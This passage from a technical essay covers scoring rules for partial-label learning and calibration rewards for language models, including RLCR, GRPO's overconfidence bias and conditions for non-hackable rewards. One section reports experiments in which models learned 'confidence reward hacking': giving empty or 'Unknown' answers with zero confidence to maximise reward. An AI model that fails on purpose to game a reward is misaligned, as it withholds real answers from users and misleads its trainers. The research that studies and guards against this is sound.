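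Cabannes and colleagues give an example in which the other two losses fail under these conditions. The three answers can be read as the grades low, medium and high. Confusing neighbouring grades gives a loss of 1, and confusing low with high gives a loss of 2. The true grade is always high. The rater marks all three grades in five eighths of cases, and {high}, {medium, high} and {low, high} in one eighth each. Because "high" is in every set, its infimum loss is zero. The expected average loss is lowest for "medium", at 0.73 compared with 0.81 for "high". The expected supremum loss is also lowest for "medium", which is never more than one grade away from any marked answer.

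They also simulated a sensor that measured the size of a signal but lost its sign 70% of the time. A set might then contain the values from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. The average loss pulled the estimate towards 0, which is outside the set, while the infimum loss produced a curve that passed through the sets. On two real classification datasets, the infimum loss did better than the average loss when only the most common class received extra labels, and the two did equally well when the extra labels were spread uniformly.

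Cabannes and colleagues call an ordinary loss "proper" if it is zero only when the prediction is exactly right. This is a much weaker requirement than rewarding true probabilities. The linear loss from the pass-or-fail example meets this requirement, even though it rewards claiming certainty.

### What the infimum loss rewards

The running example doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem, because questions that look identical have different answers. If the ordinary loss only counts errors, minimising the infimum loss means choosing the answer that appears in the most sets. For the even-handed rater, A is in 75% of sets, B in 65% and C in 60%, so the learner correctly chooses A. For the rater who favours B, B is in 93% of sets and A in only 67%, so the learner chooses B.

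With the Brier loss, the learner is led to misreport its probabilities even by the even-handed rater. The most favourable answer in a set is always the one the learner gives the highest probability. If the learner ranks A above B and B above C, it therefore treats {A, B} and {A, C} as evidence for A, and {B, C} as evidence for B. The first two make up 75% of the sets and the third makes up 25%, so the best report with that ranking is (0.75, 0.25, 0). If the learner ranks A first and C second, the best report is (0.75, 0, 0.25).

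Both reports have an expected loss of 0.375, compared with 0.48 for the true probabilities, and no other report does as well. The learner becomes overconfident in A and rules out either B or C, though B is right 30% of the time and C 20%, and more data would not correct this. The infimum version of the logarithmic loss has the same two best reports.

The preference for certainty is clearest when the marks carry no information. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the rater always marks both. The candidate-sum loss is zero for every report, so it favours none of them. The infimum version of the logarithmic loss is 0.69 for a report of (0.5, 0.5) but zero for a report that puts all the probability on either answer.

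Hüllermeier notes the same effect in losses for two-class problems and defends it. These losses are meant to separate the classes as well as classify correctly, so they reward a clear decision even when the label is missing. He also shows that if a label is very uncertain, a confident prediction against it can have a lower loss than a hesitant prediction in its favour. Rewarding confidence in this way may help a classifier find a boundary between well-separated groups, but it makes the loss unsuitable for estimating probabilities.

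### Probabilities, order and the top answer

Cid-Sueiro and colleagues define two goals that are less demanding than reporting the true probabilities. A loss is *ranking-calibrated* for a given rater if its best report always ranks the answers in the correct order of probability. It is *classification-calibrated* if its best report always gives the highest probability to the most likely answer. Every strictly proper loss is ranking-calibrated, and every ranking-calibrated loss is classification-calibrated.

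The table compares the best reports under Brier versions of four losses when the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The forward loss uses each rater's own mixing matrix.

| Loss | Even-handed rater | What is right for that rater | Rater who favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Probabilities | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| Average | (0.375, 0.325, 0.3) | Order | (0.335, 0.465, 0.2) |
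| Infimum | (0.75, 0.25, 0) or (0.75, 0, 0.25) | Top answer | (0.07, 0.93, 0) or (0, 0.93, 0.07) |
| Supremum | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Nothing | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

The supremum loss scores every pair by its less probable member, so the learner minimises it by giving all three answers equal probability. For the rater who favours B, only the forward loss gets even the top answer right.

Cid-Sueiro and colleagues recommend a simple loss for ranking, which adds up the ordinary losses for all the marked answers. For a rater who always marks two answers, this is twice the average loss. It gives the right order if the rater meets two conditions. For any given truth, every wrong answer must be equally likely to enter the set. The true answer must also be more likely to enter than a wrong one, by a margin λ that is the same for every truth. The share of sets that contain answer y is then

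constant + λp_y,

where the constant is the same for all answers. Ranking the answers by how often the rater marks them is therefore the same as ranking them by probability. For the even-handed rater, the share is 0.5 + 0.5p_y.

These conditions cover a rater who includes the true answer with probability α, which may be less than 1, and each wrong answer independently with a lower probability β. The designer doesn't need to know either rate. If the rates are unknown, no loss on the set can be proper for all such raters, as the case of independent extra answers showed. Learning only the order of the answers, and not their probabilities, therefore lets the designer use a rater they know much less about. The loss also has no subtracted terms, so it avoids backward correction's problem of having no lower bound.

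Their 2014 results also give upper bounds on how much the rater's habits can vary. With three answers and all eight possible marks, including the empty set, a mixing matrix has 21 free entries. For a given loss built by adding and subtracting ordinary losses, at most 13 of these can vary freely if the loss must be proper, and at most 16, one more per answer, if it only has to rank the answers.

Requiring only the right top answer doesn't increase this number further. Cid-Sueiro and colleagues proved that the two kinds of calibration allow exactly the same raters for losses of this kind. This is because the loss must work for all possible true probabilities, and the learner's scores for A and B depend on weighted sums of those probabilities. If the comparison between A and B is right whenever one of them is the most likely answer, it must also be right when C is. For a single set of true probabilities,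 a loss can find the top answer without ordering the others correctly. The infimum loss, for example, finds A but not the order of B and C.

Bacaicoa-Barber and Cid-Sueiro found sufficient conditions for both kinds of calibration in their wider family of forward and backward losses. It is still an open question which loss is best when only the order or the top answer matters.

### Guessing the true answer during training

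Minimizing the infimum loss is difficult because an early mistake can reinforce itself. Suppose a learner facing the even-handed rater starts by ranking B above A and A above C. It treats {A, B} and {B, C} as evidence for B, and {A, C} as evidence for A. Its report moves to (0.35, 0.65, 0), which still ranks B first, so small changes cannot improve it. The expected loss there is 0.455, but the learner could reach 0.375 by ranking A first.

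Lv, Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed PRODEN in *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning* to reduce this risk. It starts by giving every answer in a set equal weight, then weights each in proportion to its current probability, as Wu and colleagues' method does. In their image tests, PRODEN did better than a version that gave all the weight to the most probable answer and one that kept the weights equal.

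PRODEN is meant to approximate the infimum loss, but its softer weights are the ones expectation-maximization uses for the candidate-sum loss. With the logarithmic loss and the even-handed rater, these weights leave the true probabilities unchanged, whereas giving all the weight to the leading answer would push the reported probabilities towards (0.75, 0.25, 0). Lv and colleagues prove that the infimum loss finds the right classifier only when the answer to each question is certain and no wrong answer always appears with it in the set. The softer weights can recover probabilities in cases that this theorem does not cover.

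*Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* (2020) derived the same algorithm from an explicit model in which the rater is equally likely to mark any set that contains the true answer, except the set of all answers. In its tests on CIFAR-10, with sets generated by this model, PRODEN's algorithm reached 78.5% accuracy, the candidate-sum loss 75.7% and a forward loss designed for complementary labels 73.6%. When the sets came from a rater who fitted the model poorly, the figures fell to 68.2%, 56.1% and 51.3%.

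PRODEN and the candidate-sum loss have the same best reports, so PRODEN's advantage must come from how it trains. With the logarithmic loss, the two methods would make identical updates if PRODEN recalculated its weights before every step, but it uses the weights from its previous pass through the data.

*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares 27 methods, including on CIFAR-10 images with label sets marked by people. Ten crowd workers selected one or more possible labels for each image. One version of the data combines all ten workers' labels, and another keeps only the largest set from a single worker, which often leaves out the true label. The table gives accuracy with a ResNet and settings chosen without true labels.

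| Method | Combined labels | Largest single set |
|---|---|---|
| PRODEN | 86.0% | 75.0% |
| Candidate-sum loss | 80.7% | 71.8% |
| Forward, for complementary labels | 81.2% | 70.0% |
| Average, absolute error | 55.1% | 55.6% |
| Average, generalized cross-entropy | 74.2% | 75.2% |
| DIRK, a more complex method | 85.9% | 80.3% |

PRODEN did well, but no method was best everywhere. DIRK clearly led on the largest single sets with this network, but with a DenseNet it fell to 70.5%, below PRODEN's 72.7%. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) likewise reports that early, simple methods often beat later, more complicated ones. The forward method in the table was designed for complementary labels, so its result doesn't show how well a forward loss built from the workers' own mixing matrix could do.

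The average losses in the table use ordinary losses that cannot become infinite. *On the Robustness of Average Losses for Partial-Label Learning* (Lv and colleagues, 2021) proves that such average losses are robust under mild assumptions, while those based on cross-entropy (the logarithmic loss) may not be. This robustness doesn't guarantee truthful probabilities. For example, absolute error is the linear loss multiplied by a constant, and with the even-handed rater, its average version leads the learner to give A a probability of 1.

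### When the top answer is enough

A person sorting photographs may need only the most likely label, so a loss that trains a model to get this label right can be adequate even if the model's probabilities are wrong. The top label can also be enough for choosing between trained models. Wang and colleagues measured how often a model's top answer fell inside the marked set, which is 1 minus the infimum version of the error count. They proved that a higher expected rate means higher accuracy if the rater chooses uniformly among the sets containing the truth, or adds each wrong answer independently with the same probability.

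This measure also worked well on the crowd workers' sets, which didn't satisfy those assumptions. For PRODEN on the combined labels, choosing the settings with this measure gave 86.0% accuracy, compared with 85.9% using true labels. Another measure, which estimated accuracy from the models' probabilities, was less reliable. For the forward method on the largest single sets, the settings it selected had an average accuracy of 43.1%, compared with 70.0% for the simple count and 70.5% for true labels.

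The simple count fails when a wrong answer enters the sets too often. With the rater who favours B, a model that always answers B gives an answer in the set 93% of the time but is right only 30% of the time. A model that always answers A gives an answer in the set 67% of the time but is right 50% of the time. Choosing the model with the higher count would therefore mean choosing the less accurate one.

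A user who must decide whether to act on an answer needs an accurate probability as well as the right top answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −2, and declining to answer scores 0. If A has a true probability of 0.5, answering A loses 0.5 on average, so the user should decline. The infimum loss leads the learner to report 0.75 even with the even-handed rater, so answering appears to gain 0.25 on average.

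## Asking for the probability that an answer will be accepted

To help a user decide whether to act on an answer, a language model can state its confidence along with the answer. The rater then accepts or rejects the answer, and the designer can score the confidence with an ordinary Brier or logarithmic loss. But the model also chooses the answer, so it can influence the event whose probability it reports.

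Suppose for now that the rater accepts every right answer and no wrong ones. In the running example, the rater then accepts A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and never accepts nonsense. If the rater made mistakes, the model would learn to predict whether the rater accepts an answer, not whether the answer is right.

### Rewarding acceptance alone

The usual reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one encourages the model to answer A, which earns 0.5 on average. But the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so "A, 50% sure" and "A, 99% sure" earn the same. The reward is therefore proper but not strictly proper. It also encourages guessing, because an answer with a 1% chance of being accepted earns 0.01 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

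*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with this reward and then asked it how confident it was in its answers. Almost all the stated confidences were between 0.9 and 1, but only 63% of the answers were right.

### Subtracting a Brier penalty

Their alternative, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier loss from the reward for acceptance. If a is 1 when the rater accepts and 0 when the rater rejects, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

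a − (c − a)².

With a confidence of 0.5, for example, the model earns 0.75 if the rater accepts and −0.25 if not. For an answer that the rater accepts with probability p, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (c − p)².

The second term is zero only when c = p, so the model does best to report p honestly, whichever answer it gives. Its expected reward is then p², which is 0.25 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.04 for C, so it should also give the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both results.

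The proof extends to other proper losses. Suppose the designer gives a reward of λ for acceptance and subtracts a proper loss. Giving the answer most likely to be accepted still maximizes the model's expected reward if, at every stated confidence c, the loss after acceptance exceeds the loss after rejection by at most λ. For the Brier loss, this excess is (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c, which is at most 1. For the logarithmic loss, it is ln((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches 0, so no fixed reward for acceptance is large enough.

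Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They kept both paragraphs for a third of the questions, removed one for another third and removed both for the rest, so the model often had to guess. The test questions included both paragraphs. They also trained a separate copy of the model on 15,000 mathematics problems.

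The table gives accuracy and calibration error. Calibration error is computed by sorting the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's mean confidence and its share of right answers.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
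| Acceptance only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Acceptance only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.10 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and greatly reduced the calibration error. The classifier in the third row is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. It did almost as well on HotpotQA, but it requires running two models.

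Calibration alone doesn't show whether a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong HotpotQA answer, the RLCR model gave the right answer higher confidence 69% of the time, compared with 66% for the classifier and 50% (chance) for the model trained only on acceptance. On mathematics, the classifier did better than RLCR, with 78% compared with 67%.

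On six other datasets, the model trained on HotpotQA with RLCR had an average calibration error of 0.21. This is still large, but the untrained model's error was 0.40, and acceptance-only training raised it to 0.46. Results on a single dataset can be misleading. For example, the acceptance-only model looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it always states a confidence of 85% to 100% and happened to get about 90% of those questions right.

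RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it gives a confidence. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained on acceptance alone reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. RLCR helped some models more than others, reducing the error from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

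### How failing on purpose can pay

Under a proper loss, a model does best by reporting its true confidence in whichever answer it gives, but some answers still earn more than others. Suppose the reward is the Brier penalty alone, with nothing added for acceptance. An honest model then earns −p(1 − p) on average, where p is the probability that its answer will be accepted. This is −0.25 for A, −0.21 for B and −0.16 for C, so the most likely answer earns the least. A nonsense answer with a confidence of 0 earns more than any of them, exactly 0, because the model has correctly predicted that the rater will reject it.

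Damani and colleagues tried this reward on the model that had reached 63% accuracy with acceptance-only training, and its accuracy fell to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so it was perfectly calibrated.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel et al., 2025) also scores only the confidence, using a logarithmic loss clipped to keep it finite. According to Damani and colleagues, applying such a reward only to the part of the output that discusses and states the confidence can preserve accuracy, because training then doesn't directly reward changing the answer. Their Brier version of this approach kept 62.0% accuracy, with a calibration error of 0.08.

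Adding a reward for acceptance removes the problem only if the confidence penalty is small enough relative to that reward. If the Brier penalty has weight k, an honest model receives an average reward of p − kp(1 − p), which is p² when k = 1 and 2p² − p when k = 2. The table compares these with a reward of 1 for acceptance minus the logarithmic loss.

| Probability of acceptance | Brier, weight 1 | Brier, weight 2 | Logarithmic, weight 1 |
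|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (failing on purpose) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 (answer C) | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.3 (answer B) | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 (answer A) | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With a weight of 2, failing on purpose earns more than any honest attempt with a probability below 0.5, and answering A ties with it. With the logarithmic reward, failing on purpose earns more unless the model has an answer with a probability above about 0.65. Tan and colleagues call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. All three rewards are strictly proper for the confidence, so checking that property alone would not reveal the difference.

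### Conditions that rule it out

Tan and colleagues consider any reward that pays f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. They call it non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- *Interpretability*: f(c) increases with the stated confidence and g(c) decreases.
- *Proper scoring*: for an answer with probability p, stating c = p earns the most on average.
- *Best effort*: the average reward for an honest model increases with p.

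A weaker version of the definition also allows the rewards to be equal. The acceptance-only reward meets this version because it never favours a worse answer or a false confidence.

Their theorem gives a simple test for smooth f and g. A reward is weakly non-hackable exactly when there is a function h(c), never positive, such that

f′(c) = (c − 1)h(c) and g′(c) = c · h(c),

and f(c) is at least as large as g(c) as c approaches 0. If h(c) is always negative, the reward is strictly non-hackable.

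The equations for the slopes guarantee proper scoring. As the model raises its stated confidence c, its expected reward changes at the rate pf′(c) + (1 − p)g′(c), which equals (c − p)h(c). Because h is negative, this rate is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above p, so expected reward is highest at c = p.

An honest model always has an incentive to give its best answer if f is at least as large as g at a confidence of zero. As the model's answer becomes more likely to be right, its expected reward rises at the rate f(p) − g(p), where p is its confidence. This gap is smallest at zero because f increases with p and g decreases. With a weight of k on the Brier penalty, a right answer given with zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward meets the condition only if k is at most 1. The logarithmic reward fails because f falls to minus infinity as confidence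 approaches zero.

In Savage's geometry, proper scoring means that the honest model's expected reward is a convex function of p. Best effort also requires that this function never decreases. The function p² meets both requirements, while 2p² − p is convex but fails the second because it decreases until p = 0.25. Tan and colleagues also show that interpretability follows from proper scoring, so requiring it excludes no further rewards.

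### Did models learn to fail?

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with these rewards. They used a version of HotpotQA with two, one or none of the relevant paragraphs, and DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on HotpotQA and on the medium-difficulty problems from DeepMath.

| Reward | Both paragraphs | One paragraph | No paragraphs | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
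| Acceptance only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% |
| Acceptance and Brier, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
| Acceptance and Brier, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Acceptance and logarithmic, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Acceptance and logarithmic, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 40.6% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

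The results largely fit the theory. With a Brier weight of 2, the HotpotQA model lost about a sixth of its accuracy when it had both paragraphs and more than half when it had neither, so it mostly stopped giving its best answers to the questions it was least likely to get right. The logarithmic reward, which favors failing over a wider range of probabilities, reduced accuracy more.

Tan and colleagues also show responses from the last step of training with a Brier weight of 2, when the model responded to each question eight times. For one question, all eight responses contained an answer, with confidences of 60% or 70%. For another, six of the eight were non-answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, and for a third, all eight were.

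Hackable rewards did not always lead to hacking. On BigMath, another mathematics dataset, a Brier weight of 2 barely affected accuracy even on hard problems (31.9%, compared with 32.3% for acceptance only). Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, kept its accuracy on the modified HotpotQA questions with the logarithmic reward, but not with a Brier weight of 2. Damani and colleagues also saw no hacking with the logarithmic reward on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%. But their test questions included both paragraphs, so they might not have noticed if the model gave up when paragraphs were missing.

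The same logarithmic reward failed in a simpler task, where their model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. With RLCR's Brier penalty, the model was right 34.4% of the time. With the logarithmic reward, it almost always gave the invalid answer "−1" with a confidence of 0, a reply the prompt had explicitly offered for cases of real doubt.

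Training can reinforce giving up only if the model already does it sometimes, which may explain part of this variation. Before training, Qwen 3 4B declined to answer 27% of HotpotQA questions with no relevant paragraphs, but only 4% of hard DeepMath problems. Training with either hackable reward made it give up more often on HotpotQA, but not on DeepMath. Damani and colleagues suspect that model size matters too, and that larger models may be more likely to hack a reward. The models in these experiments had at most about 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how the largest models would behave.

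Even a non-hackable reward may give a model little incentive to try answering. After training on acceptance only, Qwen 3 4B declined 6% of the questions with no relevant paragraphs and got 21.3% right. With a Brier weight of 1, it declined 25% and got 18.9% right. A likely reason is that the expected reward with this weight, p², is almost flat near zero. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, compared with 0.1 under the acceptance-only reward. Halving the Brier weight would raise the expected reward for that answer to 0.055 and keep the reward strictly proper.

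### Penalties for wrong answers

Sometimes a designer wants the model to give up when its answer is unlikely to be accepted. A Brier weight k above 1 has this effect, because failing then earns more than trying whenever p is below (k − 1)/k. But "I don't know" and an invented answer with zero confidence earn the same reward. A separate reward for abstaining avoids this.

Kalai and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2026, argued that scoring models only for right answers encourages them to guess and so to state falsehoods. As Tan and colleagues describe their scheme, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold that the designer chooses. An answer with probability p then earns, on average,

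p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p is above t, so the model should answer above the threshold and abstain below it. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 3 at a threshold of 0.75. The user who lost 2 for a wrong answer had a threshold of 2/3.

A single threshold only encourages the model to judge whether its confidence is above or below that value. Damani and colleagues tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 0.5. The model reached 62.1% accuracy on HotpotQA, but when they later asked for its confidence, the calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

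Averaging over many thresholds makes the expected reward depend on the exact confidence the model states. The model states a confidence c, and the designer then draws a threshold t at random. If c is above t, the answer is scored; otherwise the model is treated as abstaining. A model that understates its confidence misses thresholds at which answering has a positive expected reward, and one that overstates it answers at thresholds where the expected reward is negative. Failing on purpose never helps either, because at every threshold an answer that is more likely to be accepted earns at least as much on average as one that is less likely.

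If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, the average rewards for right and wrong answers are

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt.

Tan and colleagues, building on work by two other groups, prove that these rewards are weakly non-hackable for any continuous, non-negative weights with a finite integral for f. They also prove the converse, that every weakly non-hackable reward has this form, apart from fixed bonuses for right and wrong answers. The bonus for a right answer must be at least as large as the bonus for a wrong one. RLCR is the case w(t) = 2(1 − t), which puts more weight on low thresholds. The integrals are then 2c − c² and −c², which are the rewards RLCR gives for right and wrong answers.

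The weights also determine whether overconfidence or underconfidence lowers the expected reward more. If every threshold has equal weight, a right answer gets a reward of c and a wrong one gets c + ln(1 − c). For an answer with a 0.7 probability of being right, stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05. Under RLCR, either error lowers it by 0.04.

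A reward can have the right optimum and still train a model poorly. This equal-weight reward is strictly non-hackable, but it reduced Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on medium-difficulty DeepMath problems to 22.6%, compared with 38.0% for RLCR's reward. Tan and colleagues suggest that heavy penalties for overconfidence favour low-confidence responses early in training. These are less often right, so the model has fewer correct answers to learn from.

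### When the training algorithm distorts the reward

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples several responses to each question, subtracts their average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of their rewards. Training then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that dividing by the standard deviation causes overconfidence even when the reward is strictly proper.

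In their experiments, the model only predicts the probability of a yes/no event, without choosing an answer, and receives a logarithmic reward when the outcome is known. They first used artificial questions from 20 categories with known probabilities. With GRPO, a very simple model learned to predict 0.99 for every category with a probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below it. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing the activity of a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The table gives the calibration errors.

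| Training algorithm | Artificial questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

RLOO and PPO, two other common algorithms, don't divide by the group's standard deviation. All four versions were about equally good at predicting the more likely outcome, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

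A small group of predictions shows why the division matters. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and the model predicts 0.68, 0.69, 0.71 and 0.72. The prediction of 0.72 gets a logarithmic reward 0.028 above the group's average if the event happens and 0.068 below it if not. Weighted by the outcomes' probabilities, these differences average −0.0004, so training barely pushes the model away from 0.7.

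But the four rewards are also more spread out when the event doesn't happen, so GRPO divides the loss by a larger number than the gain. The results are about +1.26 and −1.28, which average +0.50, so training pushes the model towards higher predictions. When the predictions in a group are close together, the division makes gains and losses nearly equal in size, as they are under the linear loss, which rewards claiming certainty. The same happens with a Brier reward. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias when they calculated GRPO's updates for that reward, though they didn't train a model with it.

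Damani et al. and Tan et al. both removed the division from their training algorithms, so it can't explain the hacking in their experiments. A developer who used RLCR's reward with standard GRPO might not get the same calibration.

### Rounded confidences

Language models usually state their confidence as a whole percentage, so they often can't report the exact probability. Tan and colleagues prove that, under any proper reward of the kind they study, one of the two permitted values on either side of the true probability is always a best report, though not necessarily the nearer one. Suppose the model can only say 5%, 15%, 25% and so on, and the true probability is 9.5%. The best report under the Brier penalty is 5%, which is closer, but under the logarithmic loss it is 15%, because that loss penalizes very low probabilities more heavily when the answer is right.

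Rounding can also affect the incentive to fail on purpose. Under RLCR, every answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, whether it is right or wrong. If the model can only state multiples of 10%, its best report for an answer with a 4% chance of being right is 0, so making an honest attempt earns no more than writing nonsense.

Tan and colleagues avoided a confidence of exactly 0 by converting a stated percentage s to (s + 0.5)/101, which makes the lowest possible confidence 1/202. This minimum also explains why the logarithmic reward with a weight of 0.19 did no harm in their tests. At that weight, a right answer gets a lower reward than a wrong one only at confidences below 1/203, which the conversion cannot produce.

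The confidence scale caused problems in some training runs. Qwen 2.5 3B's average confidence stayed at about 10% for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. In one response, the model found the right answer, explained that it came directly from one of the sources, and gave a confidence of 10. Tan and colleagues think the model probably read the 0-to-100 scale as 0 to 10. The problem mostly disappeared when they repeated the runs with the same rewards.

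## When several answers are right at once

When one answer is most likely to be accepted, as A was in the last section, a reward for acceptance is highest if the model always gives that answer. But many questions have several equally good answers, such as different proofs of the same theorem. The reward then doesn't determine how often the model should give each one, and training often leaves it giving only one.

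### Any mixture of the best answers earns the same

Let q_A, q_B and q_C be the probabilities with which a model gives each answer, and let a_A, a_B and a_C be the chances that the rater accepts them. Under the many-right reading, the chances of acceptance need not add up to 1. A reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection averages

q_A a_A + q_B a_B + q_C a_C,

which is linear in the model's probabilities. If a* is the highest of the three chances, the average falls short of a* by

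q_A(a* − a_A) + q_B(a* − a_B) + q_C(a* − a_C).

None of these terms is negative, so the shortfall is zero exactly when every answer the model gives has the highest chance of acceptance, a*. How the model divides its probability among those answers makes no difference. Suppose the rater accepts A and B 90% of the time each, and C 40% of the time. A model scores 0.9 on average whether it always answers A, alternates between A and B, or answers B 80% of the time and A the rest.

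*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) both trace the loss of variety in language models trained on pass-or-fail rewards to this indifference. The reward determines which answers are good, but not how often the model should give each one. If a trained model always answers A, a user can't tell whether B is wrong or just as good.

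The total probability that a model places on the acceptable set has the same weakness. Its average over the marked sets is again q_A a_A + q_B a_B + q_C a_C, because a_A is the combined frequency of the sets that contain A. The candidate-sum loss, which takes the logarithm of this total, still has the weakness if the set is always {A, B}, because the loss is zero whenever q_A and q_B add up to 1.

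If the acceptable set varies between questions that look identical, the logarithm favours a particular mixture of answers, but not a useful one. Suppose the rater marks {A, B} in 60% of cases, {A} in 30% and {B} in 10%. The candidate-sum loss is lowest when the model answers A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25. This model gives an acceptable answer 85% of the time, while always answering A would succeed 90% of the time. The probabilities also differ from the chances that A and B are acceptable, which are 0.9 and 0.7.

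Another common loss sums −ln q_y over the correct answers. Volkovs, Larochelle and Zemel (2011), in *Loss-sensitive Training of Probabilistic Conditional Random Fields*, point out that it also requires the model to split its probability equally among them. If A and B are both correct, the loss is 1.39 for an even split and 2.41 for a split of 0.9 to 0.1, although the rater would accept every answer from either model.

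### How training settles on one answer

Since every mixture of the best answers earns the same reward, the training procedure decides which one the model ends up with. Consider a network that turns raw scores into probabilities with softmax and currently gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The rater accepts A and B. A gradient step on the candidate-sum loss raises the score of each accepted answer by an amount proportional to

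q_y (1/Q − 1),

where Q is the total probability of the accepted answers, here 0.5. The push is 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, so A's lead grows, and the next push favours A even more.

Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning*, prove that one accepted answer eventually takes all the probability unless other training examples counteract this. In their demonstration, a small network had 100 possible outputs and one training example that allowed three of them. Of those three, the one that happened to start with the highest probability came to dominate. They designed a replacement, the Libra-loss, that raises the scores of all accepted answers equally and so preserves the ratios between their probabilities. This also helps under the one-truth reading, where the early leader may be wrong and the learner needs to keep some probability on the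 alternatives.

Reinforcement learning adds chance to this process, because the model learns only from the responses it samples. Lochab and colleagues analysed GRPO, the training algorithm described in the last section. Every correct response in a group gets the same credit, so an answer that appears five times gets five times as much credit as one that appears once. In their simulation with three correct outputs, even a model that started with equal probabilities collapsed onto one of them, and chance determined which. Rare answers are unlikely to recover. An answer with a probability of 1% has only an 8% chance of appearing in a group of eight responses, and when it doesn't appear, it loses probability to the correct answers that do.

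The drift slows as the model stops making mistakes, because a group in which every response passes provides no learning signal in GRPO. But by then much of the variety may be gone, and the reward does nothing to restore it.

### A separate probability for each answer

To find out which answers are acceptable, a designer can ask for a separate probability for each answer, without requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. Whether each answer is acceptable is then a yes/no event, so the designer can score each probability with its own Brier loss. The sum of these losses is strictly proper for the probabilities that each answer is acceptable.

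Separate probabilities don't show which answers are acceptable *together*. Suppose that in a group of questions that look identical to the learner, only A is acceptable on half and only B on the other half. In a second such group, A and B are both acceptable on half of the questions and neither is on the rest. The best report for both groups is 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, with an expected loss of 0.5. But someone who can try both answers will always succeed in the first group and fail half the time in the second.

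A third report, the probability that A and B are both acceptable, resolves the ambiguity in this example. That probability is 0 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. Since "both are acceptable" is also a yes/no event, a Brier loss on it rewards reporting the true probability. But the number of combinations grows quickly with more answers.

Whether the combinations matter depends on the task. Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012) found this in *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification*, when they compared two ways of scoring a predicted set of labels. Hamming loss counts the labels that the prediction gets wrong, while subset 0/1 loss counts the whole prediction as wrong if it contains any error. According to *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020), a separate probability for each label is always enough to find the best prediction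 under Hamming loss, but not in general under subset 0/1 loss.

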